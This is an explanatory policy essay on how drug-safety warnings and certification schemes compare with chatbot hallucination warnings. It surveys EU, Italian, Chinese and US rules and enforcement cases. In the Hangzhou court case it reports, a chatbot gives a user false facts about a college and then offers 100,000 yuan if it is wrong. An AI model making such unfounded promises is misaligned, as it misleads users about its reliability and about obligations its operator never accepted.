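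These steps also keep people from a drug they need. In a study of 418 patients that Mccullough cites, 44% of non-white patients and 30% of white patients started late, paused or stopped early because of practical problems with iPLEDGE. The chair of an FDA advisory committee suggested in 2011 that the programme might have "maximized our ability to control people". In February 2026 the FDA approved looser rules that let doctors accept home pregnancy tests once treatment has begun and remove a 19-day wait for patients who missed their first prescription, according to its *iPLEDGE Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)*.

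### Few programmes could show success

Isotretinoin has more data than most drugs with a REMS. In 2013 the HHS Office of Inspector General looked at the FDA's reviews of 49 programmes and found that the agency judged only seven to be meeting all their goals:

| Strictest measure in the programme | Met all goals | Did not | FDA reached no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification, testing or similar steps | 1 | 8 | 10 |
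| Communication plan for doctors | 2 | 10 | 7 |
| Medication Guide only | 4 | 3 | 4 |

A programme that only has to inform patients probably has easier goals than one that has to prevent birth defects, so the bottom row doesn't show that leaflets work best. A programme that missed one goal may also still have achieved something. But the most common reason for falling short was that patients didn't know enough about the risks, which was a problem in 14 of the 21 programmes that the FDA judged to be failing.

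In many of the undecided cases, the companies' reports lacked information the FDA had requested, and the FDA had no power to punish them for leaving it out. In others, the companies relied on surveys that were too small or badly designed. In later research, *Patient and Caregiver Experiences With and Perceptions of Risk Evaluation and Mitigation* notes that little is known about whether the strictest programmes make drug use safer, and *Physician experiences with and perceptions of risk evaluation and mitigation strategy programs* describes the evidence as mixed. But the FDA's reviewers concluded in 2023 that iPLEDGE had met its goals in each of the five latest reporting periods.

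### A warning that may have done harm

The dispute over antidepressants is about whether a warning discouraged prescribing more than the FDA intended. In trials with children and teenagers, about 4% of those on antidepressants had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% of those on a placebo. No one in the trials died by suicide. The FDA issued an advisory in 2003 and a boxed warning in 2005, which it extended to young adults in 2007. It wanted doctors to keep prescribing the drugs where appropriate and watch patients more closely.

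In *Intended and unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings*, Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues (2024) found 34 studies of the warnings' effects and judged 11 rigorous enough to use. Only one of the 11 measured whether doctors monitored patients more, and it found no evidence that they did. Several found that young people got less care. Visits to doctors for depression fell by 20% to 40% and antidepressant use by 20% to 50%, according to The Hospitalist. Poisonings with psychiatric drugs and deaths by suicide then rose. Soumerai concluded that the warnings may now do more harm than good, as HMP Global Learning Network reported.

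The fall in treatment is easier to attribute to the warnings than the rise in deaths is. The warnings reached the whole country at once, so researchers have to use earlier trends to estimate what would have happened without them, and many other things affect suicide rates. In 2014, Catherine Barber and two colleagues raised a related objection to an earlier study by some of the same researchers, arguing that poisonings with psychiatric drugs are a poor measure of suicide attempts and that other data showed no increase.

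Even the undisputed part matters for chatbots, because a warning meant to make people careful can make them stop using something that helps them. A study that counts only avoided errors will miss this. A developer that added strong medical warnings to a chatbot would need to find out how many users saw a doctor instead and how many just stopped asking.

### How far chatbots resemble drugs

Drug companies and AI developers both know things about their products that users can't find out for themselves, and both sell products that remain risky after reasonable efforts to make them safer. The second similarity is weaker, because developers can remove many of a chatbot's errors, while nobody has made isotretinoin safe in pregnancy in the forty years since its approval. Its makers can only control who takes it and what those people know about the risk. AI developers therefore have less reason to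 rely on teaching users.

The FDA's way of choosing between measures is worth copying even if chatbots aren't like drugs. It reserves compulsory steps for serious risks that milder measures can't control, and it has to consider the burden those steps place on patients. A legislator following this approach would consider milder measures before requiring every ChatGPT user to take a training course.

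Other parts of the system are harder to apply to AI. A drug has a short list of approved uses, even if doctors sometimes prescribe it for others. iPLEDGE could teach one danger and test for one outcome, whereas a chatbot might make many kinds of errors, such as inventing a court case or misreading a chart.

The figures on a drug's label also come largely from trials in people with the condition it treats, while a chatbot's published error rate usually comes from the model answering test questions with no user involved. Bean's medical study showed how badly such a rate can predict results when people use the model.

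Drug regulation is also slow. The FDA told isotretinoin's manufacturers to relax iPLEDGE in November 2023, and the changes took effect 32 months later, in August 2026. (Doctors could use home tests in the meantime because the agency chose not to enforce the old rule.) In the Stanford research, known weaknesses of language models lasted an average of 16 months, half as long as the iPLEDGE changes took. Isotretinoin is as dangerous in pregnancy as it was in 1982, so a late wording change does little harm. If OpenAI had to wait 32 months for approval of a warning, it would often be warning people about a model they no longer used.

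The biggest difference may be that no doctor stands between Claude and the customer. A warning to the headphone shop can't replace one to the customer, although Anthropic could argue that the shop is its learned intermediary because it chose Claude and deals with the customer. The shop doesn't see Claude's answers before the customer does, so it can't consider each one the way a doctor considers each patient before prescribing. It also has no training in how language models fail.

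### Which layer suits which tool

The best template for a general chatbot's warnings is the label on a non-prescription medicine. The chatbot's label would give a few facts about the current model's worst weaknesses, with numbers where the developer has good ones, and advice on what to do about them. Before release, the developer would test the label by showing ordinary users a mixture of answers and asking which ones they would check. The test would need separate pass marks for the most dangerous mistakes, as with naloxone. Each new model would need a new test, but one with several hundred people online could be done in days, so it needn't delay a release for long.

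A Medication Guide is a worse model. OpenAI's and Anthropic's help pages already do a similar job, and a 1,900-word approved document that patients only partly understand would not improve on them. A compulsory quiz would probably teach users a fact or two, but some people who passed iPLEDGE's quiz still became pregnant. Requiring a quiz would also subject over a billion people to a kind of measure that the FDA reserves for a few dozen drugs.

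The prescriber's label suits tools for doctors and lawyers well because a trained person stands between the model and the patient or client. A developer could give a hospital or law firm detailed error rates for each task and the conditions under which it measured them, and expect professionals to understand them. This information wouldn't be enough for the riskiest tasks. In the Pakistani trial, physicians with 20 hours of AI training still did worse when ChatGPT's recommendations contained planted errors.

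For those tasks, iPLEDGE's most useful requirement is a negative pregnancy test before the pharmacist can supply the drug. Similarly, a legal tool could block the export of a brief until it had matched every citation to a court database, and a hospital tool could hold back a dose until a pharmacist had confirmed it. Certifying users would make sense only where a tool would be too dangerous to offer without it, which is the test the FDA applies to drugs.

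People use a public medical chatbot without a professional to guide them, so its label should meet the same standard as the label on a medicine sold without a prescription, with higher pass marks for emergencies. The antidepressant warnings are a reason to also test whether the label makes people ignore good advice. A label should fail if it teaches people to doubt the chatbot's advice on doses but also leads them to ignore its advice to call an ambulance.

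## What regulators require now

No regulator appears to require AI developers to show that ordinary users understand where their chatbots fail. By comparison, the FDA may require the maker of an over-the-counter medicine to show that consumers understand its label. Most current AI rules require only a notice. A few aim to improve understanding, but mainly among a company's own staff or businesses that build on its model.

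### Europe's AI Act

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. *Transparency Obligations for All AI Systems* (Barata Mir, 2025) quotes a passage from the Act's preamble that calls for giving businesses and the public different information. Transparency includes "duly informing deployers of the capabilities and limitations" of a system, while the people it affects should be told about "their rights".

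Under the Act, a "provider" develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. A "deployer" uses an AI system for anything other than private purposes. If the headphone shop puts its own name on an assistant built on Claude, the shop is probably the provider of the assistant, while Anthropic is the provider of the model. A customer who chats with the assistant for private purposes is neither a provider nor a deployer.

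Four articles matter most here:

| Article | Who must act | For whom | What they must do | Aim | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers | Their staff and people acting for them | Support AI literacy | Understanding | February 2025, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
| 13 | Providers of high-risk systems | Deployers | Supply instructions that cover accuracy and limitations | Understanding | December 2027 or August 2028 |
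| 50 | Providers of systems that talk to people | Anyone who talks to one | Say that it is an AI | Notice | August 2026 |
| 53 | Providers of general-purpose models | Companies that build on them | Explain capabilities and limitations | Understanding | August 2025 |

Only Article 50 covers ordinary consumers, and it doesn't require anyone to mention errors.

### Lessons for staff

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, rewrote Article 4 with effect from 27 July 2026. Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy of their staff" and of anyone else who runs or uses AI for them. The measures must suit these people's knowledge and experience, the setting in which they use the AI, and the people on whom they use it.

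A law firm that gives its lawyers ChatGPT therefore has to help them learn to use it. OpenAI has to do this for its own employees, but not for people who use ChatGPT at home. The European Commission's *AI literacy questions and answers*, written before the amendment, lists "a client" among those who might act on a company's behalf, but it describes such people as broadly under the organisation's remit, which hardly fits a shopper asking about her own headphones.

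The original article was stricter. According to interface, a European think tank, it required companies to ensure a "sufficient" level of literacy as best they could. Under the new version, companies don't have to guarantee any particular level for any individual. Parliament and the Council explained that strict obligations didn't suit every kind of company and burdened smaller ones in particular. In November 2025, the Commission had proposed going further by replacing the companies' duty with one for governments to encourage literacy. In *EU AI Act* (2026), AI Campus, a German platform with free AI courses, welcomed the decision to keep the article.

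The amended Article 4 shows how a law could require companies to teach users without holding them responsible for what each user learns. It requires effort suited to the audience, so it doesn't have to define how much understanding is enough. But a company might comply with a slide show that users don't remember. National market surveillance authorities enforce the article, according to the European Commission's *AI talent, skills and literacy*, and the AI Act sets no EU-wide fine for breaching it.

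The EU AI Act leaves teaching the public mostly to governments. Under a passage in its preamble, reproduced by Springlex (2024), the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states, should help the Commission promote public awareness of AI's benefits and risks. The passage also encourages voluntary codes of conduct on AI literacy. A preamble guides how courts read a law but doesn't create obligations by itself.

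### Instructions for businesses

Article 13 comes closest to requiring the kind of label that drug companies write for doctors. It covers high-risk systems, such as those for screening job applicants, marking exams or deciding who gets credit. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the provider's instructions must state how accurate the system was in tests, describe known circumstances that could lower its accuracy and, where appropriate, give its performance for specific groups of people. Deployers must also be able to understand the instructions and use them to interpret the output.

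Article 14 also requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency to trust the output automatically. That may be hard to achieve, judging by the trial with AI-trained physicians in Pakistan.

Neither article applies yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed these rules, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use and 2 August 2028 for those that are part of regulated products. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on what its provider intends it for, so a general chatbot doesn't become high-risk just because someone asks it a medical question.

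*Article 53* of the EU AI Act already applies to general-purpose models such as Claude. It requires Anthropic to give companies that build on its model enough information to have "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations". This standard is ambitious, but the minimum contents listed in *Annex XII* are modest. They include the model's release date, number of parameters, licence and training data, but not its error rate. Anthropic does have to include evaluation results in the documentation it keeps for regulators.

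The headphone shop could therefore receive every item on the list without learning how often Claude invents a return period. Anthropic would still have to meet the general standard of "good understanding", which the article doesn't define and which might require an error rate. The article also doesn't require the shop to pass anything on to customers.

Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights don't have to supply this documentation, unless the model is in the Act's "systemic risk" category for the most capable models. The exemption makes sharing models cheaper, but it also means that a shop running such a model on its own computers, with no developer monitoring the answers, may know less about its model's weaknesses than one that pays Anthropic for access.

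The Digital Omnibus added one more specific duty. If a company turns somebody else's general assistant into a high-risk system, for example by adapting it to screen job applicants, the original provider must tell that company about "known limitations and failure modes", where relevant to meeting the Act's requirements. The provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying beforehand that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, and a sentence in the terms of service can be enough.

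### Telling people that it is an AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. Providers must tell people clearly from the start of the first interaction, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also requires companies to tell users in advance that a product relies on generative AI.

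The Commission expects such notices to help people "calibrate their trust in the content". They can help someone who would otherwise think she was chatting with a human shop assistant. But the notices don't have to mention that the AI can make mistakes, so they can be less informative than ChatGPT's reminder to check important information.

The notice that users are dealing with an AI may also be missing where most people use AI, because companies can omit it when this is obvious. The Commission judges what is obvious by the standard of an average person who is reasonably well informed and observant, and wants companies to interpret the exception narrowly. But OpenAI could plausibly argue that anyone who opens ChatGPT knows it is an AI.

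### Italy's three investigations

The Italian Competition Authority (AGCM, 2026) has taken Europe's most direct action on hallucinations. It investigated three chatbot services for telling users too little about the risk of false answers. It relied on older consumer law, Italy's rules against unfair commercial practices, which cover free services and apply even if no one was harmed.

The AGCM argued that choosing one chatbot over another is a "commercial decision". *Delibera 273/25/CONS* (2025), from Italy's communications regulator, AGCOM, quotes this reasoning. The AGCM said that without a proper warning, people would choose DeepSeek mistakenly believing they could fully rely on its answers.

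All three companies settled by offering commitments, which the AGCM made binding. It closed the cases without finding that any of them had broken the law. Translated into English, the main commitments were:

| Service | Permanent notice in the chat | Other commitments |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | "AI-generated content. Always check the accuracy of the answers, which may contain inaccuracies." | A similar notice at sign-up, a banner on sensitive answers, terms in Italian, work to reduce hallucinations |
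| Mistral's Le Chat | "Le Chat can make mistakes. Check the answers. Find out more." | A fuller warning in the terms, more links to them, the whole website in Italian |
| NOVA AI | A warning in Italian about hallucinations | A clear statement of how the service relates to the chatbots it offers |

#### DeepSeek

The AGCM opened the case against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, in April 2025. DeepSeek answered that no AI company has solved the problem of hallucinations and that it had already warned its users. The old notice under the text box read "Generated by AI, for reference only", in English even for people who wrote in Italian (AGCM, 2025). Answers on sensitive subjects carried a nearly identical line.

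In the new version, answers on subjects such as medicine, law and finance end with a banner: "This answer is generated by AI. Check its accuracy." This may be the only targeted warning that a regulator has made binding on a general chatbot. Unlike the permanent notice, it shows users which subjects need care. But users don't learn from it which errors are likely, how to check the answer or whom to consult, and the wording is the same whether they ask about a medicine dose or a tax deadline.

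The AGCM judged the permanent notice effective because of its wording, language, visual prominence and link to the terms. It thought the word "always" made the message stronger. But it didn't cite any test with users, and the experiments on general notices give little reason for such confidence. "Always" is also questionable advice, because in the earlier example of 100 questions at work, checking everything left the user worse off than checking only the citations.

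DeepSeek also promised to reduce the number of hallucinations. DeepSeek's *Formulario impegni* (2025), the form in which it set out its commitments, describes a plan in three stages:

1. Before training, filter unreliable material out of the data.
2. In later training, use specially written questions and answers, and a reward model that penalises hallucinated responses.
3. When people use the chatbot, let it search the web and favour authoritative sources.

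The second stage is informative because developers rarely disclose whether they penalise false answers in training. DeepSeek told the regulator that identifying and penalising hallucinations was the main aim of its improvements to the reward model. The form doesn't mention rewarding the model for admitting that it doesn't know, so the model may still have an incentive to guess. The third stage depends partly on users, who have to press a button to turn on the search.

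The AGCM considered the notices sufficient to meet its concerns, but it particularly welcomed the technical promise. Neither the form nor the decision sets a target rate or names a test. The regulator can easily check whether a banner is on the screen, but it would have much more trouble proving that DeepSeek had done too little about hallucinations. DeepSeek had 90 days to carry out its plan and 120 days to report back, and it faces a fine of €10,000 to €10 million if it doesn't comply.

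The commitments do include some teaching, but only for DeepSeek's employees, who were to attend workshops on Italian consumer law.

#### Mistral

Mistral, a French developer, argued that everybody knows AI systems hallucinate. It also pointed to a help centre page on hallucinations, a pop-up that led new users to its terms, and advice in its answers, which generally told users to check them where necessary. It said Italian consumer law didn't apply before 29 May 2025, when it began to promote Le Chat in Italy with the phone company Iliad. The AGCM opened its case five days later.

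A ruling on the common-knowledge defence could have been useful, since American courts generally don't require warnings about obvious dangers. But Mistral offered commitments, and the decision, AGCM (2026), doesn't resolve whether the defence is valid. The regulator accepted a notice containing information most people already know, with a link to more detail.

Mistral's revised terms explain the limitations better than its short notice does. The terms warn users not to treat the output as their only source of truth or as a substitute for legal, tax or medical advice. Mistral put links to them on its sign-up and login pages, in the chat and in the app stores. On phones, where there is less room, Mistral shortens the notice to "Possible errors in answers. Find out more." Users have to follow that link to learn anything specific, and in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, most participants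 opened no source links.

By the time of the February 2026 decision, Mistral had done everything except translate its website. It had four months to finish the translation, including the help pages on hallucinations. Translation is easy to overlook, but Italians who can't read English won't understand an explanation in English, however good it is.

#### NOVA AI

NOVA AI, a service from Scaleup Yazilim, gives people access to several chatbots through one app rather than building its own model. Besides adding a warning, the company agreed to explain that the app doesn't combine or process the chatbots' answers, and to describe each chatbot in more detail.

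Without that explanation, a customer might think that an app with several chatbots compares their answers and catches mistakes, when each answer comes from one model and isn't checked further. The case also shows that the AGCM doesn't rely on the developer alone to warn users. If the headphone shop's assistant served Italian customers, the AGCM could presumably demand a notice from the shop, regardless of what Anthropic had told the shop.

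#### Who else the cases affect

GALA, a network of advertising lawyers, notes that the DeepSeek decision doesn't directly bind other AI companies. But it shows them what the AGCM will accept, which is roughly what ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude already display. So the cases mainly bring companies that do less up to the industry's usual practice.

That result fits poorly with the AGCM's own theory. If people need the warning to choose sensibly between chatbots, it should help them tell the chatbots apart, but it can't do that once every service displays nearly the same line.

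The communications regulator, AGCOM, also claims authority over such cases. In its view, DeepSeek works like a search engine and falls under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The AGCM replied that web search is optional in DeepSeek. As evidence, it typed "Hi, how are you?" into Google and DeepSeek. Google returned results about a song by Dalida, while DeepSeek generated a conversational reply. AGCOM has reserved the right to take its own action.

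### China's duty to guide users

China has the rule that sounds most like a duty to teach. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have applied to services for the public since August 2023. Article 10 requires providers to state the intended users and uses of their services, and to guide users towards a "scientific and rational" understanding of generative AI and lawful use of it.

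This is the only rule here that both covers ordinary users and aims at understanding. But the article doesn't specify what companies have to teach or how to measure whether users have learned it. A provider could probably claim to comply by publishing a help page. The article also pairs "rational" understanding with lawful use, which suggests that the government was thinking about users' conduct as much as about false answers.

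China's April 2023 draft would have required providers to take appropriate steps to stop users from relying too heavily on generated content. The final version limits that protection to minors. A separate article requires providers to take effective measures to make the content more accurate and reliable, so Chinese law requires companies to improve the product as well as guide its users.

No publicised penalty appears to be based on the duty to guide users. China's internet regulator began a campaign against misuse of AI in April 2025, and its targets included hallucinations in medical and financial services. The regulator criticised companies for lacking safety controls suited to those fields. In the first phase, it took action against more than 3,500 AI products, mostly over problems such as illegal content and missing registration.

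In China, the Hangzhou Internet Court has held that a chatbot provider must point out the service's limits prominently and take reasonable steps to make it reliable, but doesn't have to guarantee that every answer is accurate. A user had asked a chatbot about a college and got false information about one of its campuses. When the user objected, the chatbot offered to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The court held that the offer didn't bind the company and rejected the claim for damages. The company had displayed warnings on its welcome page and in the chat, and the court thought this was enough.

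### American cases about exaggerated claims

No general US federal law requires chatbot developers to warn users about false answers, and New York's governor vetoed a state bill that would have required this. Some states have narrower rules. Since January 2025, California has required clinics to tell patients when generative AI wrote a message about their health, and to explain how to reach a person. Clinics are exempt if a licensed professional reads the message first. The exemption makes sense because a professional can remove errors that a patient given only a notice would have to find.

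Otherwise, American regulators have mostly relied on laws against deception. These let them act when a company exaggerates how accurate its AI is.

#### Pieces Technologies

The Dallas company Pieces Technologies sold hospitals software that summarises patients' records. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general announced a settlement after an investigation found that this figure was probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied breaking the law and paid no fine.

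A claim like that takes a lot of evidence. Even if testers found no severe hallucinations, they would have to examine about 300,000 summaries to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1 in 100,000. They would also need a precise definition of "severe".

Under the settlement, Pieces has to explain what any advertised figure means and how the company calculated it. For five years, it must also tell hospitals about any training its products require and any known limitations, including the risks to patients from inaccurate output. Its documentation has to let hospitals understand the output, watch for patterns of error and avoid misuse.

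The settlement requires much more than a notice. Its content resembles the EU's Article 13, and it took effect years earlier, though for only one company. Pieces must give the explanation to hospitals but doesn't have to tell patients anything. The attorney general said it was up to hospitals to decide whether an AI product was appropriate and to train their employees accordingly.

#### DoNotPay

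DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, accused it of deceiving customers. According to the FTC, the company never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer and never had lawyers check the quality of its legal features.

The order became final in February 2025. DoNotPay had to pay $193,000 and may not advertise its service as performing like a real lawyer unless it has sufficient evidence. It also had to write to people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023 to warn them about the limitations of its legal features.

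That letter is a rare case of an American regulator making an AI company explain a product's limits directly to consumers. But it came years after some of them had relied on the service, and those who had already sent off a faulty legal document could do little with the warning. The order corrected a false impression DoNotPay created, so it doesn't imply that a company with more modest advertising would owe its customers the same explanation.

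#### After DoNotPay

The FTC brought a similar case in 2025 against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado had advertised 98% accuracy, but the FTC alleged that the tool was only 53% accurate on general text in independent tests, little better than chance. Workado had to notify its customers of the order and stop making accuracy claims it couldn't support.

These cases make it riskier to publish an inflated figure, but they don't require developers to publish an accurate one. A developer that advertises a hallucination rate needs evidence for it, while one that says only "can make mistakes" has almost nothing to prove. A cautious company might therefore prefer the vaguer statement, even though the precise one would help users more. A rule requiring every developer to publish results from the same test would remove the advantage of being vague.
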